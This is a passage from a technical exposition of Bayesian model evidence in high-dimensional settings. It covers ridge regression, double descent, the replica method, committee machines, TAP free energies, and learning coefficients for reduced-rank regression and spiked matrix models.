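The formula also applies beyond linear models. Hodgkinson and colleagues use a theorem of El Karoui to show that many smooth kernels behave like the linear kernel when the input dimension grows in proportion to n. The determinant formula still holds when features have unequal variances, as in the power-law spectra above, but the eigenvalue distribution is different.

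### One thousand observations and two thousand parameters

With n = 1,000, d = 2,000, s = 1 and independent standard Gaussian features, α = 1/2 and the equation for v becomes v² + v/2 − 1 = 0. Its positive root is 0.781, so the data remove only 22% of the signal's prior variance.

The three terms in the bracket are 0.577, 0.495 and −0.438. Half their sum is 0.317, so the expected complexity term is about 317 nats. The generalization error falls from ½ log 2 = 0.347 nats with no data to ½ log 1.781 = 0.289 nats, so an average of 0.317 nats over the first thousand observations is about right.

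The population loss here is K(w) = ½|w − w_0|², so the model is regular and λ = d/2 = 1,000. The fixed-dimension penalty (d/2) log n is 6,908 nats. The scale-dependent coefficient λ(n) is n times the generalization error, or 289.

| α | n (d = 2,000) | Complexity term (nats) | (d/2) log n | λ(n) | λ(n) as a share of d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 68 | 5,298 | 67 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 317 | 6,908 | 289 | 29% |
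| 1 | 2,000 | 580 | 7,601 | 481 | 48% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 989 | 8,294 | 693 | 69% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 2,356 | 9,903 | 944 | 94% |
| 100 | 200,000 | 4,610 | 12,206 | 995 | 99.5% |

For large α the equation gives v ≈ 1/α at any signal-to-noise ratio, so λ(n)/d = (α/2) log(1 + v) tends to 1/2 and the slope returns to its fixed-dimension value. The constant −(d/2) log d remains, as in the first Gaussian example. At n = 200,000 this constant lowers the penalty from 12,206 to 4,605 nats, within 5 nats of the correct value.

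At α = 1/2, a 1% increase in the number of observations adds 2.9 nats to the complexity term, and a 1% increase in the signal-to-noise ratio s adds 2.2. The second figure comes from MacKay's effective dimension, which is 438 here. Half of that, 219, is the slope of the complexity term against log s. Less noise only improves precision along the 1,000 directions that the data already measure, whereas a new observation also measures a new direction.

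### Why the volume bound gives 739 nats

The earlier volume bound replaces the sample loss with the population loss K. For this model, the bound is a Gaussian integral with value

(d/2) log(1 + n/d) + ½ n/(1 + n/d) = 405 + 333 = 739 nats,

more than twice the true complexity term. Its slope against log n is 556, nearly twice λ(n).

Part of the gap arises because n samples constrain at most n directions. The population loss rises equally in all 2,000 directions, but the likelihood is constant along 1,000 of them. Keeping the actual features and averaging the loss only over the noise would give 597 nats if all 1,000 eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d were equal to 1, but gives 536 nats when they follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

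The limit on the number of directions explains 142 nats of the gap, and the unequal eigenvalues explain 61. The remaining 219 come from the noise, as in the million-parameter example. None of these is negligible when n and d are comparable.

### Choosing the ridge penalty by maximizing the evidence

In practice s is unknown, and a common remedy is empirical Bayes, which chooses the values of s and the noise variance that maximize the evidence. This can work even when d exceeds n. Along an eigenvector of XXᵀ/d with eigenvalue e, the component of y has variance proportional to 1 + se, so maximizing the evidence amounts to fitting a straight line to the squared components as a function of e. With n = 1,000 and d = 2,000, the 1,000 components are enough to estimate the line's slope and intercept, even though they cannot determine all 2,000 coefficients.

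Dicker (2012), in *Residual variance and the signal-to-noise ratio in high-dimensional linear models*, proved that estimators other than maximum evidence can recover the noise variance and s when d is proportional to n, even if d > n and the coefficients cannot be recovered. Hu and Li proved the corresponding result for maximum evidence. Its estimate of s converges to the true ratio even if the coefficients are fixed instead of drawn from a Gaussian, and even if the noise is not Gaussian and its variance differs between observations. The features must be independent, symmetric and equally scaled, or the analyst must know their covariance and correct for it.

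The estimate can converge slowly. Hu and Li derive its limiting variance under the additional condition that no single coefficient is too large. With Gaussian noise in the example above, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.24 around the true value of 1. The estimate gets worse as d/n grows because the eigenvalues cluster near 1, leaving little spread for estimating a slope.

In the Bayes-optimal example, the correct s is also the best choice for prediction, and with it the expected squared error of the ridge estimate is v. *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension* (2016) gives an equivalent formula for any true coefficient vector of known length, averaged over directions. The paper also shows that the Marchenko–Pastur law matters only when d/n tends to a positive constant. If d/n tends to 0, v is about d/n, and if d/n tends to infinity,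 v is about s.

### What happens near d = n

This evidence varies smoothly through d = n. The smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/d approaches (1 − √α)², which is zero at α = 1, but log(1 + sx) is smooth at x = 0. The error v also falls steadily as data accumulate, from 0.65 at α = 0.9 to 0.59 at α = 1.1.

Without a penalty, the least-squares fit divides the noise by the small eigenvalues. For d > n, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest. Its expected squared error in this example is (1 − α) + α/(1 − α), which is 1.5 at α = 1/2 and 9.1 at α = 0.9, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. Beyond the peak at α = 1, the error is 1/(α − 1), or 10 at α = 1.1. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) expresses the noise part of this error as an average of inverse eigenvalues under the Marchenko–Pastur law, which is finite only if d/n stays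 away from 1.

As d grows, the test error of such fits can fall, peak near d = n, and fall again, a pattern known as double descent. In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) fit polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine curve by this shortest-vector method. The test error is lowest near degree 5, peaks near degree 20, and declines again above degree 30. They argue that this is compatible with the evidence's penalty on complexity, because a large model with a suitable prior on its coefficients can still predict well. The ridge example supports that view, since a suitable prior removes the peak.

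However, the evidence can improve as d grows even when the features cannot help predict the labels. In the main theorem of Hodgkinson and colleagues, the labels are noise with variance 1, independent of the features, and the model assumes a noise variance below 1. When the penalty maximizes the evidence, the free energy per observation falls steadily as d/n increases. With an assumed noise variance of 0.1, their formulas give 3.17 nats at d = n/2 and 1.57 nats at d = 2n. The lowest possible value is the entropy of the labels, 1.42 nats.

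The useless features help because they supply the missing noise. As d/n grows, XXᵀ/d approaches the identity matrix, so a random combination of many features looks like independent noise. If the model assumes a variance of 1 or more, no finite penalty is optimal and the effect disappears. Hodgkinson and colleagues also observed the effect on real data. Adding columns of random Gaussian numbers to 30 features from a CT-scan dataset raised the maximized evidence, but adding copies of the features or columns of zeros did not bring the same steady improvement. The squared prediction loss under the same tuned penalty still showed double descent when the assumed noise was small.

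### Criteria for models that fit the data exactly

BIC's Laplace approximation fails when d > n because the best-fitting parameters form a surface instead of a point. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by changing variables from the d parameters to the n predictions they produce on the training inputs. The prior on parameters induces a prior on predictions, and the evidence is the same whether we integrate over parameters or predictions. The integral over predictions has only n dimensions, and its likelihood has a single peak at the observed labels.

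If the noise variance tends to zero, the evidence becomes the induced prior density at the labels. In linear regression with prior variance τ per coefficient, that density is Gaussian with covariance τXXᵀ. Let ŵ be the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly. The best τ is |ŵ|²/n, and twice the free energy per observation is then, up to a constant,

log|ŵ|² + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n.

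This is the interpolating information criterion (IIC) for linear regression. It has no term proportional to d log n. For nonlinear models, the criterion uses the Jacobian of the predictions in place of X and adds a term for the curvature of the surface of exact fits. That version relies on another Laplace approximation, which assumes that the prior has a unique, non-degenerate peak on the surface and becomes narrow around it.

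The linear criterion was tested on 1,000 handwritten digits with random features. Using BIC for d < n and IIC for d > n reproduced the double descent of the test error, except in a region around d = n where both criteria are excluded.

Assuming noiseless labels raises the free energy when the labels are noisy. In the example with 1,000 observations and 2,000 parameters, the noiseless model's free energy is 79 nats higher than the correct model's, even with the best τ. The excess grows near d = n. At α = 0.99, the noiseless model's free energy exceeds the entropy of the noise by 1.83 nats per observation, compared with 0.29 for the correct model. The criterion thus rises near d = n for the same reason as the test error of exact fits, and this rise is not a general property of the evidence.

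*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) applies the noiseless calculation to the last layer of trained networks. It treats the layer's input features as fixed and assumes that the weight matrix W is the shortest exact fit to the labels. Apart from terms shared by all models trained on the same data, the free energy then depends only on the eigenvalues of WᵀW. With the best prior scale, this part is a constant plus half the log of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean, so computing it requires no data.

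Among image classifiers trained on ImageNet, this quantity had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. The language-model results are weak evidence, since random orderings of six models would produce correlations at least this negative about 9% and 5% of the time, respectively. The quantity did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for networks that used dropout, the random deletion of features during training, before the last layer.

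Wilson and colleagues also derive the limit for large weight matrices. Trained weights do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so they use a generalization with a heavier tail. With the simplest form of this generalization, the free energy has a single minimum as a function of tail heaviness. During training, the free energy's correlation with test error was between 0.93 and 0.99. But for the image models, they fixed the prior scale using the epoch with the lowest test error, and recomputing it at each epoch gave poor correlations. The calculation also leaves out the penalty for learning the features, so it does not give the evidence of the whole network.

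### When evidence and test error disagree

A model that predicts badly from few data points and well from many can have lower evidence than one that is mediocre throughout, because the complexity term includes the errors at all smaller sample sizes. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a linear example. It uses 100 points generated from a sum of sines and cosines at nine frequencies, with coefficients that shrink as the frequency rises. It compares models with three and nine frequencies, giving every coefficient a prior variance of 1.

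The log evidence was 53.8 for the model with three frequencies and 28.9 for the model with nine, although only the larger model contains the truth and it predicted better after about 50 observations. The larger model's early losses kept its evidence lower until n = 297. These losses came from its prior rather than its number of parameters. With prior variances that shrink with frequency like those of the true coefficients, the nine-frequency model had nearly the same final fit and much higher evidence.

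Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms, which leaves the probability of the later observations given the earlier ones. Conditioning on about 85 of the 100 points reversed the ranking, with 28.9 for nine frequencies and 11.45 for three. This measure is closer to test error, but it depends on how many terms are dropped and no longer gives the posterior odds between the models.

Tuning many prior parameters can cause the opposite error. When Lotfi and colleagues used a neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained the network to maximize the evidence, the model overfitted and made confident, wrong predictions away from the data. The guarantee for the ridge penalty covers tuning only s and the noise variance, not a prior with as many adjustable parameters as a network.

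They also compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on image classification. With a narrow prior on the weights, models with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate, but with wide priors the correlation was negative. These estimates used Laplace's approximation around one peak, which heavily penalizes the number of parameters. The negative correlation may therefore come from the approximation rather than the evidence. Tuning a separate prior scale for each layer made the correlation positive again.

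## Free energies of teacher–student models from the replica method

With binary weights or labels that record only a sign, the evidence generally has no closed form like the determinant formula for ridge regression. The replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, still gives the limit of the free energy as n and d grow with α = n/d fixed. Mathematicians have since proved many of its results.

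The usual setting is a teacher–student model. The teacher has d weights w*, drawn independently from a prior with mean square ρ. Each input x is a vector of d independent standard Gaussians, and the teacher generates its label y from a distribution P(y | x·w*/√d). Linear regression, logistic regression and the perceptron, whose label is the sign of x·w*, all have this form. The student infers w* using the same prior and P, so it is Bayes-optimal.

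### Why the average is hard to compute

When α stays fixed, each new label adds a non-vanishing amount to the complexity term, so this term grows in proportion to n. The free energy divided by n varies little between datasets, so it is enough to compute its average. This is difficult because it requires the mean of −log Z, where Z is an integral over d weights that every observation couples together.

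Averaging the evidence Z before taking the log is much easier but gives the wrong answer. In the ridge example with 1,000 observations and 2,000 parameters, averaging Z over labels with the features fixed, then taking minus the log, gives a free energy that is too low by (n/2)(1 − log 2) = 153 nats, nearly half the complexity term of 317 nats. The average of Z comes mostly from datasets whose labels have half the usual variance, which almost never occur.

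### The replica method step by step

The method starts from the identity

E[log Z] = lim (1/k) log E[Z^k] as k → 0.

For a whole number k, Z^k is an integral over k students w¹, …, w^k, called replicas, which all share the same data.

The next step is to average over the data. Let w⁰ be the teacher. For a single input x, the k + 1 numbers x·w^a/√d are jointly Gaussian, with covariances

Q_ab = w^a·w^b/d.

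Averaging one observation over its input and label leaves a function J(Q) that depends only on the overlaps Q, so n independent observations give J(Q)^n.

We can now integrate over overlaps instead of weights. The prior probability of weights with overlaps near Q is roughly exp(d S(Q)) for some function S, and therefore

E[Z^k] ≈ ∫ exp{d [S(Q) + α log J(Q)]} dQ.

This integral has at most (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 variables however large d is, so Laplace's method applies. To leading order, the integral depends only on the maximum of the exponent.

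Finding that maximum for general k requires a guess about Q. The replica-symmetric guess is that every pair of different replicas has the same overlap q. This is plausible here because, given the data, the teacher has the same distribution as a draw from the posterior, which physicists call the Nishimori identity. The exponent then becomes a formula that is defined for any real k. Dividing it by k and letting k → 0 gives the answer.

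In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) carry out these steps for a small neural network and point out that one of them is not rigorous, because the original identity takes k → 0 at fixed d, whereas the calculation takes d → ∞ first. Extending a formula from whole numbers to all k is also a guess, since adding a multiple of sin(πk) would leave its values at whole numbers unchanged. Replica symmetry also needs proof.

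### An optimization over one overlap

The result of the calculation is

(1/d) E[log Z] → max over q, min over r, of ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2,

where q lies between 0 and ρ and r is nonnegative. Both functions describe problems about a single number. Up to a constant, ψ(r) is the expected log evidence for one weight w observed as √r·w plus standard Gaussian noise. Ψ(q) is the expected log-probability of one label when the student knows a part of x·w*/√d with variance q, and the rest has variance ρ − q. Information theorists call this a single-letter formula. At the optimum,

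q = 2ψ′(r) and r = 2αΨ′(q),

so the overlap q determines how precisely the data measure each weight, and that precision in turn determines q.

Subtracting the teacher's own expected loss gives an expected complexity term of d·φ(α), where φ(α) is αΨ(ρ) minus the optimal value above. For linear regression with noise variance 1,

φ(α) = min over v of I(α/(1 + v)) + (α/2)[log(1 + v) − v/(1 + v)],

where v = ρ − q is the posterior variance of the signal at a new input, and I(r) is the mutual information between one weight and its noisy measurement. For a Gaussian prior with variance s, I(r) = ½ log(1 + sr), and this is exactly the earlier ridge formula.

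Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the general formula in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Their proof requires the features to be independent with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded third moments, but not necessarily Gaussian. The prior must also have a finite third moment, and the labels must either be whole numbers or contain any nonzero amount of Gaussian noise.

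Barbier and colleagues' proof avoids replicas by constructing a family of problems indexed by t, with the original problem at t = 0. As t grows, the labels carry less information about the weights, and separate noisy measurements of each weight carry more. At t = 1, only the two single-number problems remain. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the free energy changes by a known amount plus an error, which is small if the overlap hardly fluctuates. Barbier and colleagues add a tiny amount of side information to suppress the fluctuations, then choose the path so that the rest of the error cancels. The proof relies on the Nishimori identity, so it does not cover a student with the wrong prior or noise level.

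They also prove that, for almost every α, the overlap between a posterior draw and the teacher converges to the optimal q, at least up to sign. A typical draw therefore stays a fixed distance from the teacher, relative to the size of the weights, unless q reaches ρ.

### From φ(α) to the learning coefficient

Since the complexity term is d·φ(n/d), its slope against log n is

λ(n) = d·αφ′(α).

Small changes in q and r have no first-order effect at the optimum, so φ′(α) = Ψ(ρ) − Ψ(q). This derivative is the generalization error in nats. In linear regression it equals ½ log(1 + v). Reeves and Pfister (2016) find the same result in *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Compressed Sensing with Gaussian Matrices is Exact*.

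If the prior on each weight has a smooth density, αφ′(α) tends to ½ for large α and λ(n) tends to the regular value d/2, as in ridge regression. More generally, *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) shows that if the prior consists of a continuous part and point masses, r times the remaining error of one weight tends to the fraction of the prior that is continuous. For example, if each weight is zero with probability 0.8 and Gaussian otherwise, λ(n) tends to d/10, half the expected number of nonzero weights. For some fractal priors, r times the remaining error never converges but oscillates between about 0.62 and 0.64, so λ(n)/d oscillates between about 0.31 and 0.32.

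The limit ½ also depends on smooth labels. For a noiseless perceptron with Gaussian weights, the formula gives αφ′(α) → 1, so λ(n) tends to d. A weight vector near the teacher's mislabels an input with probability proportional to its distance from the teacher's, rather than the squared distance. The prior volume of acceptable weights therefore shrinks like n^(−d) instead of n^(−d/2).

For discrete weights, the complexity term has no such logarithmic growth. It averages the information that the data carry about the weights, which cannot exceed the prior's entropy, or d log 2 for d binary weights. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* describes the same contrast for a single measurement, where the information grows like half the log of the signal-to-noise ratio for a Gaussian variable but stays bounded for a discrete one. *High-SNR Asymptotics of Mutual Information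 for Discrete Constellations with Applications to BICM* (2012) shows that in the discrete case, the gap between the information and the entropy closes exponentially fast as the signal-to-noise ratio grows.

The table evaluates the formula for linear regression with 2,000 weights, noise variance 1 and prior variance 1.

| n | Complexity term, Gaussian weights | Complexity term, weights ±1 | λ(n), Gaussian | λ(n), ±1 |
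|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 580 | 575 | 481 | 463 |
| 4,000 | 989 | 939 | 693 | 548 |
| 20,000 | 2,356 | 1,382 | 944 | 24 |

The entropy limit here is 1,386 nats. The two priors are hard to tell apart at one observation per weight, but at ten, the binary weights are almost completely known and λ(n) is nearly zero.

### Jumps in the overlap

The function of q and r can have several stationary points. As α changes, a different one can become the best, and the optimal q then jumps. Reeves and Pfister (2019) describe such phase transitions for linear models in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*. The complexity term stays continuous at the jump but has a kink, so λ(n) drops abruptly.

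For the noiseless perceptron with binary weights, a classic case, Barbier and colleagues confirm the old prediction that the student learns the teacher's rule at α ≈ 1.249. Solving the equations near this transition gives an overlap of about 0.70 just below it and 1 just above it. The generalization error falls from 0.39 nats per label to zero, and λ(n) falls from about 0.49d to zero. By then the complexity term has reached d log 2, and further labels add nothing to it to leading order.

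In an even sharper example, the labels depend only on whether |x·w*|/√d exceeds a threshold. If the threshold makes both labels equally common and the weights are binary, the student predicts no better than chance until n = d, then learns the rule all at once. Until then, each label adds the full log 2 nats to the free energy, so λ(n) rises to 0.69d before dropping to zero.

Such a jump is a property of the exact posterior, which may be very hard to compute. The standard efficient method for these models is approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates an estimated mean and variance for every weight. The overlap between its estimate and the teacher follows the two stationarity equations, applied in turn. If the method starts with little information, it can therefore stop at a stationary point that is not the best one.

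For the binary perceptron, the labels determine the teacher once α exceeds 1.249, but message passing needs α above about 1.493 to find it. With 10,000 weights, that is about 12,500 labels versus 14,900. In the threshold example, the two values are 1 and 1.566. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better than message passing in this gap. Their proof of the free energy does not depend on any algorithm, so it holds there too.

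### Exchanging the two limits

Watanabe's λ comes from letting n grow at fixed d, while the limit of αφ′(α) comes from letting n and d grow together and then letting α grow. The two procedures can give different results. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1/i², λ(n) grows only like √n until n is of order d². At n = αd, λ(n) is therefore negligible compared with d, so αφ′(α) is zero for every α, even though λ(n) tends to d/2 at fixed d.

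For linear regression with independent Gaussian features of equal variance, Reeves and Pfister proved a bound that connects the two limits. For every d and every α ≥ 4, the replica formula's error per parameter is at most C/√α, where C is a constant. The total error is therefore at most Cd/√α, which vanishes as n grows with d fixed. If φ(α) grows like ½ log α, the coefficient of log n in the fixed-dimension free energy must be d/2.

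They needed the bound to locate phase transitions. Adding one observation at a time gives equations for the error, but several error curves can solve them, each with a jump at a different α. Only one of these curves integrates to the correct complexity term at large α. Barbier and colleagues proved a theorem that covers many more models, but it takes the limit at fixed α, so it does not justify the exchange on its own.

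### Two hidden units

A committee machine is a small network in which each hidden unit outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network outputs the majority sign. Aubin and colleagues study teachers and students with K hidden units and N inputs, where K stays fixed as N and n grow. Each network has d = KN weights, and the overlap is now a K × K matrix with one entry for each pair of student and teacher units. They prove the replica formula under an unproven technical assumption and evaluate it numerically.

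With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the behaviour changes at n ≈ 2.04N, or about 1.02 observations per weight. Below this threshold, all four entries of the student–teacher overlap matrix are equal, so each student unit is equally close to both teacher units. The two student units in a single posterior draw are still different and almost perpendicular, but their posterior means are identical and do not distinguish the teacher's two units.

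Above the transition, the student's units specialise, each aligning with a different teacher unit. Because the hidden units are interchangeable, the posterior has two symmetric regions of equal weight, one for each matching of student units to teacher units. The overlap matrix describes one region at a time, since averaging over both would hide the specialisation. The extra region changes the free energy by only log 2, which is negligible compared with a complexity term of order n. The overlaps change continuously at this transition, so λ(n) is continuous but has a kink there.

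This effect requires nonlinearity, since networks with linear hidden units do not specialise. It also depends on the prior. With binary weights, the exact posterior jumps directly to the correct rule at n ≈ 1.54N, while message passing begins to specialise at 1.58N and finds the rule only at 1.99N.

When there are many hidden units, but still far fewer than inputs, specialisation is abrupt even for Gaussian weights. A specialised solution first appears at n ≈ 7.17KN, but the unspecialised one has higher evidence until n ≈ 7.65KN. The classification error stays near 0.28 up to that point, then drops suddenly. Aubin and colleagues' calculations indicate that the error of message passing stays near 0.28 until n is at least of order K²N. Other methods are needed when the width grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

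### Evidence for a particular dataset

The replica formula gives an average over datasets. The Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) free energy instead approximates the evidence of the dataset at hand by maximizing a function of a candidate posterior mean a. For linear regression with noise variance 1 and a uniform prior on the sphere |w|² = d, the function is

−|y − Xa/√d|²/(2d) − (α/2) log(1 + v) + ½ log v, with v = 1 − |a|²/d.

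Apart from a constant, its maximum approximates (1/d) log Z. The first term measures how well a fits the data, the second accounts for the remaining uncertainty in the predictions, and the third accounts for the volume of the posterior. Simpler mean-field approximations treat the weights as independent under the posterior and can get the evidence wrong when n and d are comparable.

In *Proof of the TAP Free Energy for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Yu and Liu (2025) proved that this approximation has the correct limit at every noise level, which Qiu and Sen had shown only for high noise. The difficulty was that the function can have several local maxima, and one might have exceeded the true value. Yu and Liu ruled this out by bounding the function from above with a ridge-regression objective that has a single maximum and the correct limit.

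Liu and Yu (2026), in *TAP Accuracy Below the Fluctuation Scale and Universal Posterior Geometry*, then measured the error of the TAP approximation. For a model with d weights, the log evidence of a dataset typically differs from its limiting formula by order √d nats, or order 1,000 nats with a million weights. The TAP value follows these fluctuations and stays within a bounded number of nats of the true log evidence.

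The same work shows that nearly all of the posterior lies in a thin band on the sphere, at an almost constant distance of √(vd) from the ridge estimate. These theorems depend on the spherical prior, which is close to a Gaussian one. For general independent priors, Liu and Yu cite Celentano and colleagues, who find a suitable local optimum of the TAP function, but their proof that there is only one optimum requires high noise or other restrictions.

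The problem is harder when the prior is wrong, because the teacher is no longer interchangeable with a posterior draw. Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions* that the replica-symmetric formula for linear regression remains exact if the posterior satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality. This condition guarantees that Langevin diffusion, a random process, samples the posterior quickly, and they derive the formula from the long-run behaviour of that process. The inequality holds, for instance, with enough noise or enough data. Without it, replica symmetry may fail, as it can in a related matrix model with a mismatched prior.

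Zou and Reeves (2026), in *Gaussian Comparison Theorems for High-Dimensional Posterior Inference*, instead replace the log-likelihood, viewed as a random function of the parameters, with a Gaussian one. This changes the expected free energy by at most the sum of the largest difference in means, the largest difference in covariances, and a third-moment term that accounts for the original not being Gaussian. When the log-likelihood is a sum of many weak contributions, the change per parameter can vanish in the limit. The bound holds even if the model is wrong or the posterior is far from Gaussian, with several separate peaks.

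Zou and Reeves also compare prediction errors by differentiating the free energy with respect to a small added perturbation. The limiting free energy can have a kink at a phase transition, in which case its one-sided slopes give only a lower and an upper bound on the error. The comparison does not provide the Gaussian model's free energy, which must be computed separately, using a single-letter formula where one exists.

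## Low-rank factorization of large matrices

Most of the exact free energies above are for models with λ = d/2, so they reveal little about singular models. Matrix factorization is singular because many pairs of factors have the same product, and both theories have explicit results for it. In 2005 Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for matrices of every fixed size, and the exact free energy of large matrices followed about a decade later. The two results agree when the signal in the matrix is strong, but λ can be too large by a factor of four or more when the signal is weak.

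### The learning coefficient of reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression predicts N outputs from M inputs as y = BAx plus standard Gaussian noise, where A is an H × M matrix and B is N × H. The product BA has rank at most H. Let r be the rank of the true product. Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki (2026), in *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference*, restate Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula, which has four cases:

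| Condition | λ |
|---|---|
| N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²]/8, plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd |
| N + r > M + H | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 |
| M + r > N + H | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 |
| H + r > M + N | MN/2 |

The multiplicity m is 2 when the sum in the first row is odd, and 1 otherwise. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Hayashi, 2020) reduces topic models to a matrix factorization, so they have nearly the same four cases.

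The geometry is easier to see in a version that Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, uses, which covers all four cases at once:

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + min over k of [k(N − r) + (M − r − k)(H − r − k)]/2,

where k runs from 0 to the smaller of M − r and H − r. The first term is the regular part. A matrix of rank r has r(M + N − r) free directions, and the data determine each of them at the usual cost of ½ log n. What remains is a smaller product B′A′ whose true value is zero, with B′ of size (N − r) × (H − r) and A′ of size (H − r) × (M − r).

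B′A′ can be small in several ways. Suppose A′ is within about √ε of a matrix of rank k. This confines (M − r − k)(H − r − k) coordinates of A′ to a range of order √ε. B′ must then nearly vanish on the k-dimensional image of that matrix, which confines another k(N − r) coordinates. Each confined coordinate multiplies the prior volume by √ε, adding ½ to the exponent of ε. The value of k with the fewest confined coordinates dominates the volume, and a tie between two values gives m = 2.

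With M = N = 5 and H = 3, the model has 30 parameters and d/2 = 15. If the true matrix is zero, k = 0 and k = 3 each constrain 15 coordinates, but k = 1 and k = 2 constrain only 13, so λ = 13/2 = 6.5 and m = 2. For true ranks 1, 2 and 3, λ is 8, 9.5 and 10.5. Even 10.5 is below 15, because any invertible 3 × 3 matrix G turns the factors (B, A) into (BG, G⁻¹A) without changing their product, which leaves nine directions undetermined no matter how much data there is. λ is smaller when the true rank r is lower because more of the factors are then undetermined.

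When the factors must be non-negative, they have less freedom if their product is zero, because positive and negative terms cannot cancel. In the same example with r = 0, this constraint raises λ from 6.5 to 7.5. Hayashi and colleagues prove that the constraint makes no difference when r = H, provided that the true matrix has a strictly positive factorization of that size. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for products of more than two matrices.

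### Signal strength in place of sample size

The simplest large-matrix problem has a single hidden vector u with N independent standard Gaussian entries. The data are one symmetric N × N matrix,

Y = √(s/N) uuᵀ + Z,

where Z is symmetric Gaussian noise with variance 1 off the diagonal and 2 on it. Statisticians call this a spiked matrix model, because a strong signal adds one isolated eigenvalue to the spectrum of the noise.

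There is only one matrix, so the signal strength s plays the role of n. Averaging n independent matrices of strength s_1 reduces the noise variance by a factor of n, and rescaling the average gives one matrix of strength ns_1. Log s and log n therefore differ only by a constant, so the slope of the complexity term against log s is λ(n), the scale-dependent learning coefficient.

s also measures how much information the data could provide about one entry of u. Each u_i appears in N entries of Y. If the other entries of u were known, each of those entries of Y would provide about s/N of information on u_i, or about s in total, compared with 1 from the prior.

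Using the number of matrix entries as the sample size n in BIC would give a badly wrong penalty. With N = 1,000 there are about 500,000 distinct entries, so BIC's penalty (d/2) log n is about 6,560 nats, while the correct average at s = 4 is 756 nats.

### The threshold at s = 1

If u comes from the prior, the expected complexity term is exactly the mutual information between u and Y. The replica method predicted its limit, and Lelarge and Miolane (2016), in *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation*, proved the prediction for any prior on the entries with finite variance. For a standard Gaussian prior, the information per parameter tends to

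s/4 if s ≤ 1, and ½ log s + 1/(4s) if s > 1.

To see where the two branches come from, let q again be the overlap between a posterior draw and the truth. Learning u_i from Y_ij requires knowing u_j. If the other entries have overlap q, the effective information about u_i is therefore sq instead of s. With a Gaussian prior this information produces an overlap of sq/(1 + sq), so a consistent solution must satisfy

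q = sq/(1 + sq).

One solution is q = 0. The other, q = 1 − 1/s, is positive only when s > 1, and there it gives the correct free energy. When s < 1, each round of inference reduces the overlap, and the final posterior contains no information about the direction of u to leading order.

The mean squared error for an entry of uuᵀ tends to 1 − q². It is 1 up to the threshold, which is no better than guessing zero, and (1/s)(2 − 1/s) above it. Lelarge and Miolane compare this with the error of an estimate based on the leading eigenvector of Y. The largest eigenvalue of Y/√N tends to 2, the edge of the noise spectrum, when s ≤ 1, and to √s + 1/√s when s > 1. At s = 4 it is 2.5, and the squared correlation between its eigenvector and u is 0.75. For a Gaussian prior, a suitably scaled estimate from this eigenvector achieves the smallest possible error, so a fast algorithm is as accurate as exact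 inference.

This threshold applies to estimating the signal. Testing whether any signal is present is slightly easier. The same formula gives the evidence available for that test, since the expected log-likelihood ratio between the spiked model and pure noise is about sN/4 minus the mutual information. Per parameter, this difference vanishes for s ≤ 1 and is 0.24 nats at s = 4. The theorem does not rule out a test that does somewhat better than chance below the threshold.

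### The two slopes compared

For a truth drawn from the prior, differentiating the two branches with respect to log s gives λ(n)/N:

s/4 if s ≤ 1, and ½ − 1/(4s) if s > 1.

Both equal s/4 times the mean squared error, because adding signal reveals more when the remaining error is larger. They meet at ¼ with the same derivative, so a plot of the slope has no visible kink at the threshold.

Watanabe's limit instead keeps N fixed and lets s grow. For s = 1 the population loss is K(u) = |uuᵀ − u_0u_0ᵀ|²/(4N), where u_0 is the true vector and the bars denote the root of the sum of squared entries. If u_0 is not zero, write u = u_0 + δ for a small change δ. To leading order,

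|uuᵀ − u_0u_0ᵀ|² = 2|u_0|²|δ|² + 2(u_0·δ)².

This is positive in every direction, so the model is regular near u_0 and λ = N/2. The mirror image −u_0 fits equally well, but this does not affect λ. If u_0 is zero, the loss K is |u|⁴/(4N), so the region K ≤ ε is a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/4) and volume proportional to ε^(N/4), which gives λ = N/4.

Reduced-rank regression gives the same values of λ per parameter. With H = 1 and M = N, the model has 2N parameters. The table gives λ = N − ½ when the true matrix is nonzero and λ = N/2 when it is zero, or about ½ and ¼ per parameter.

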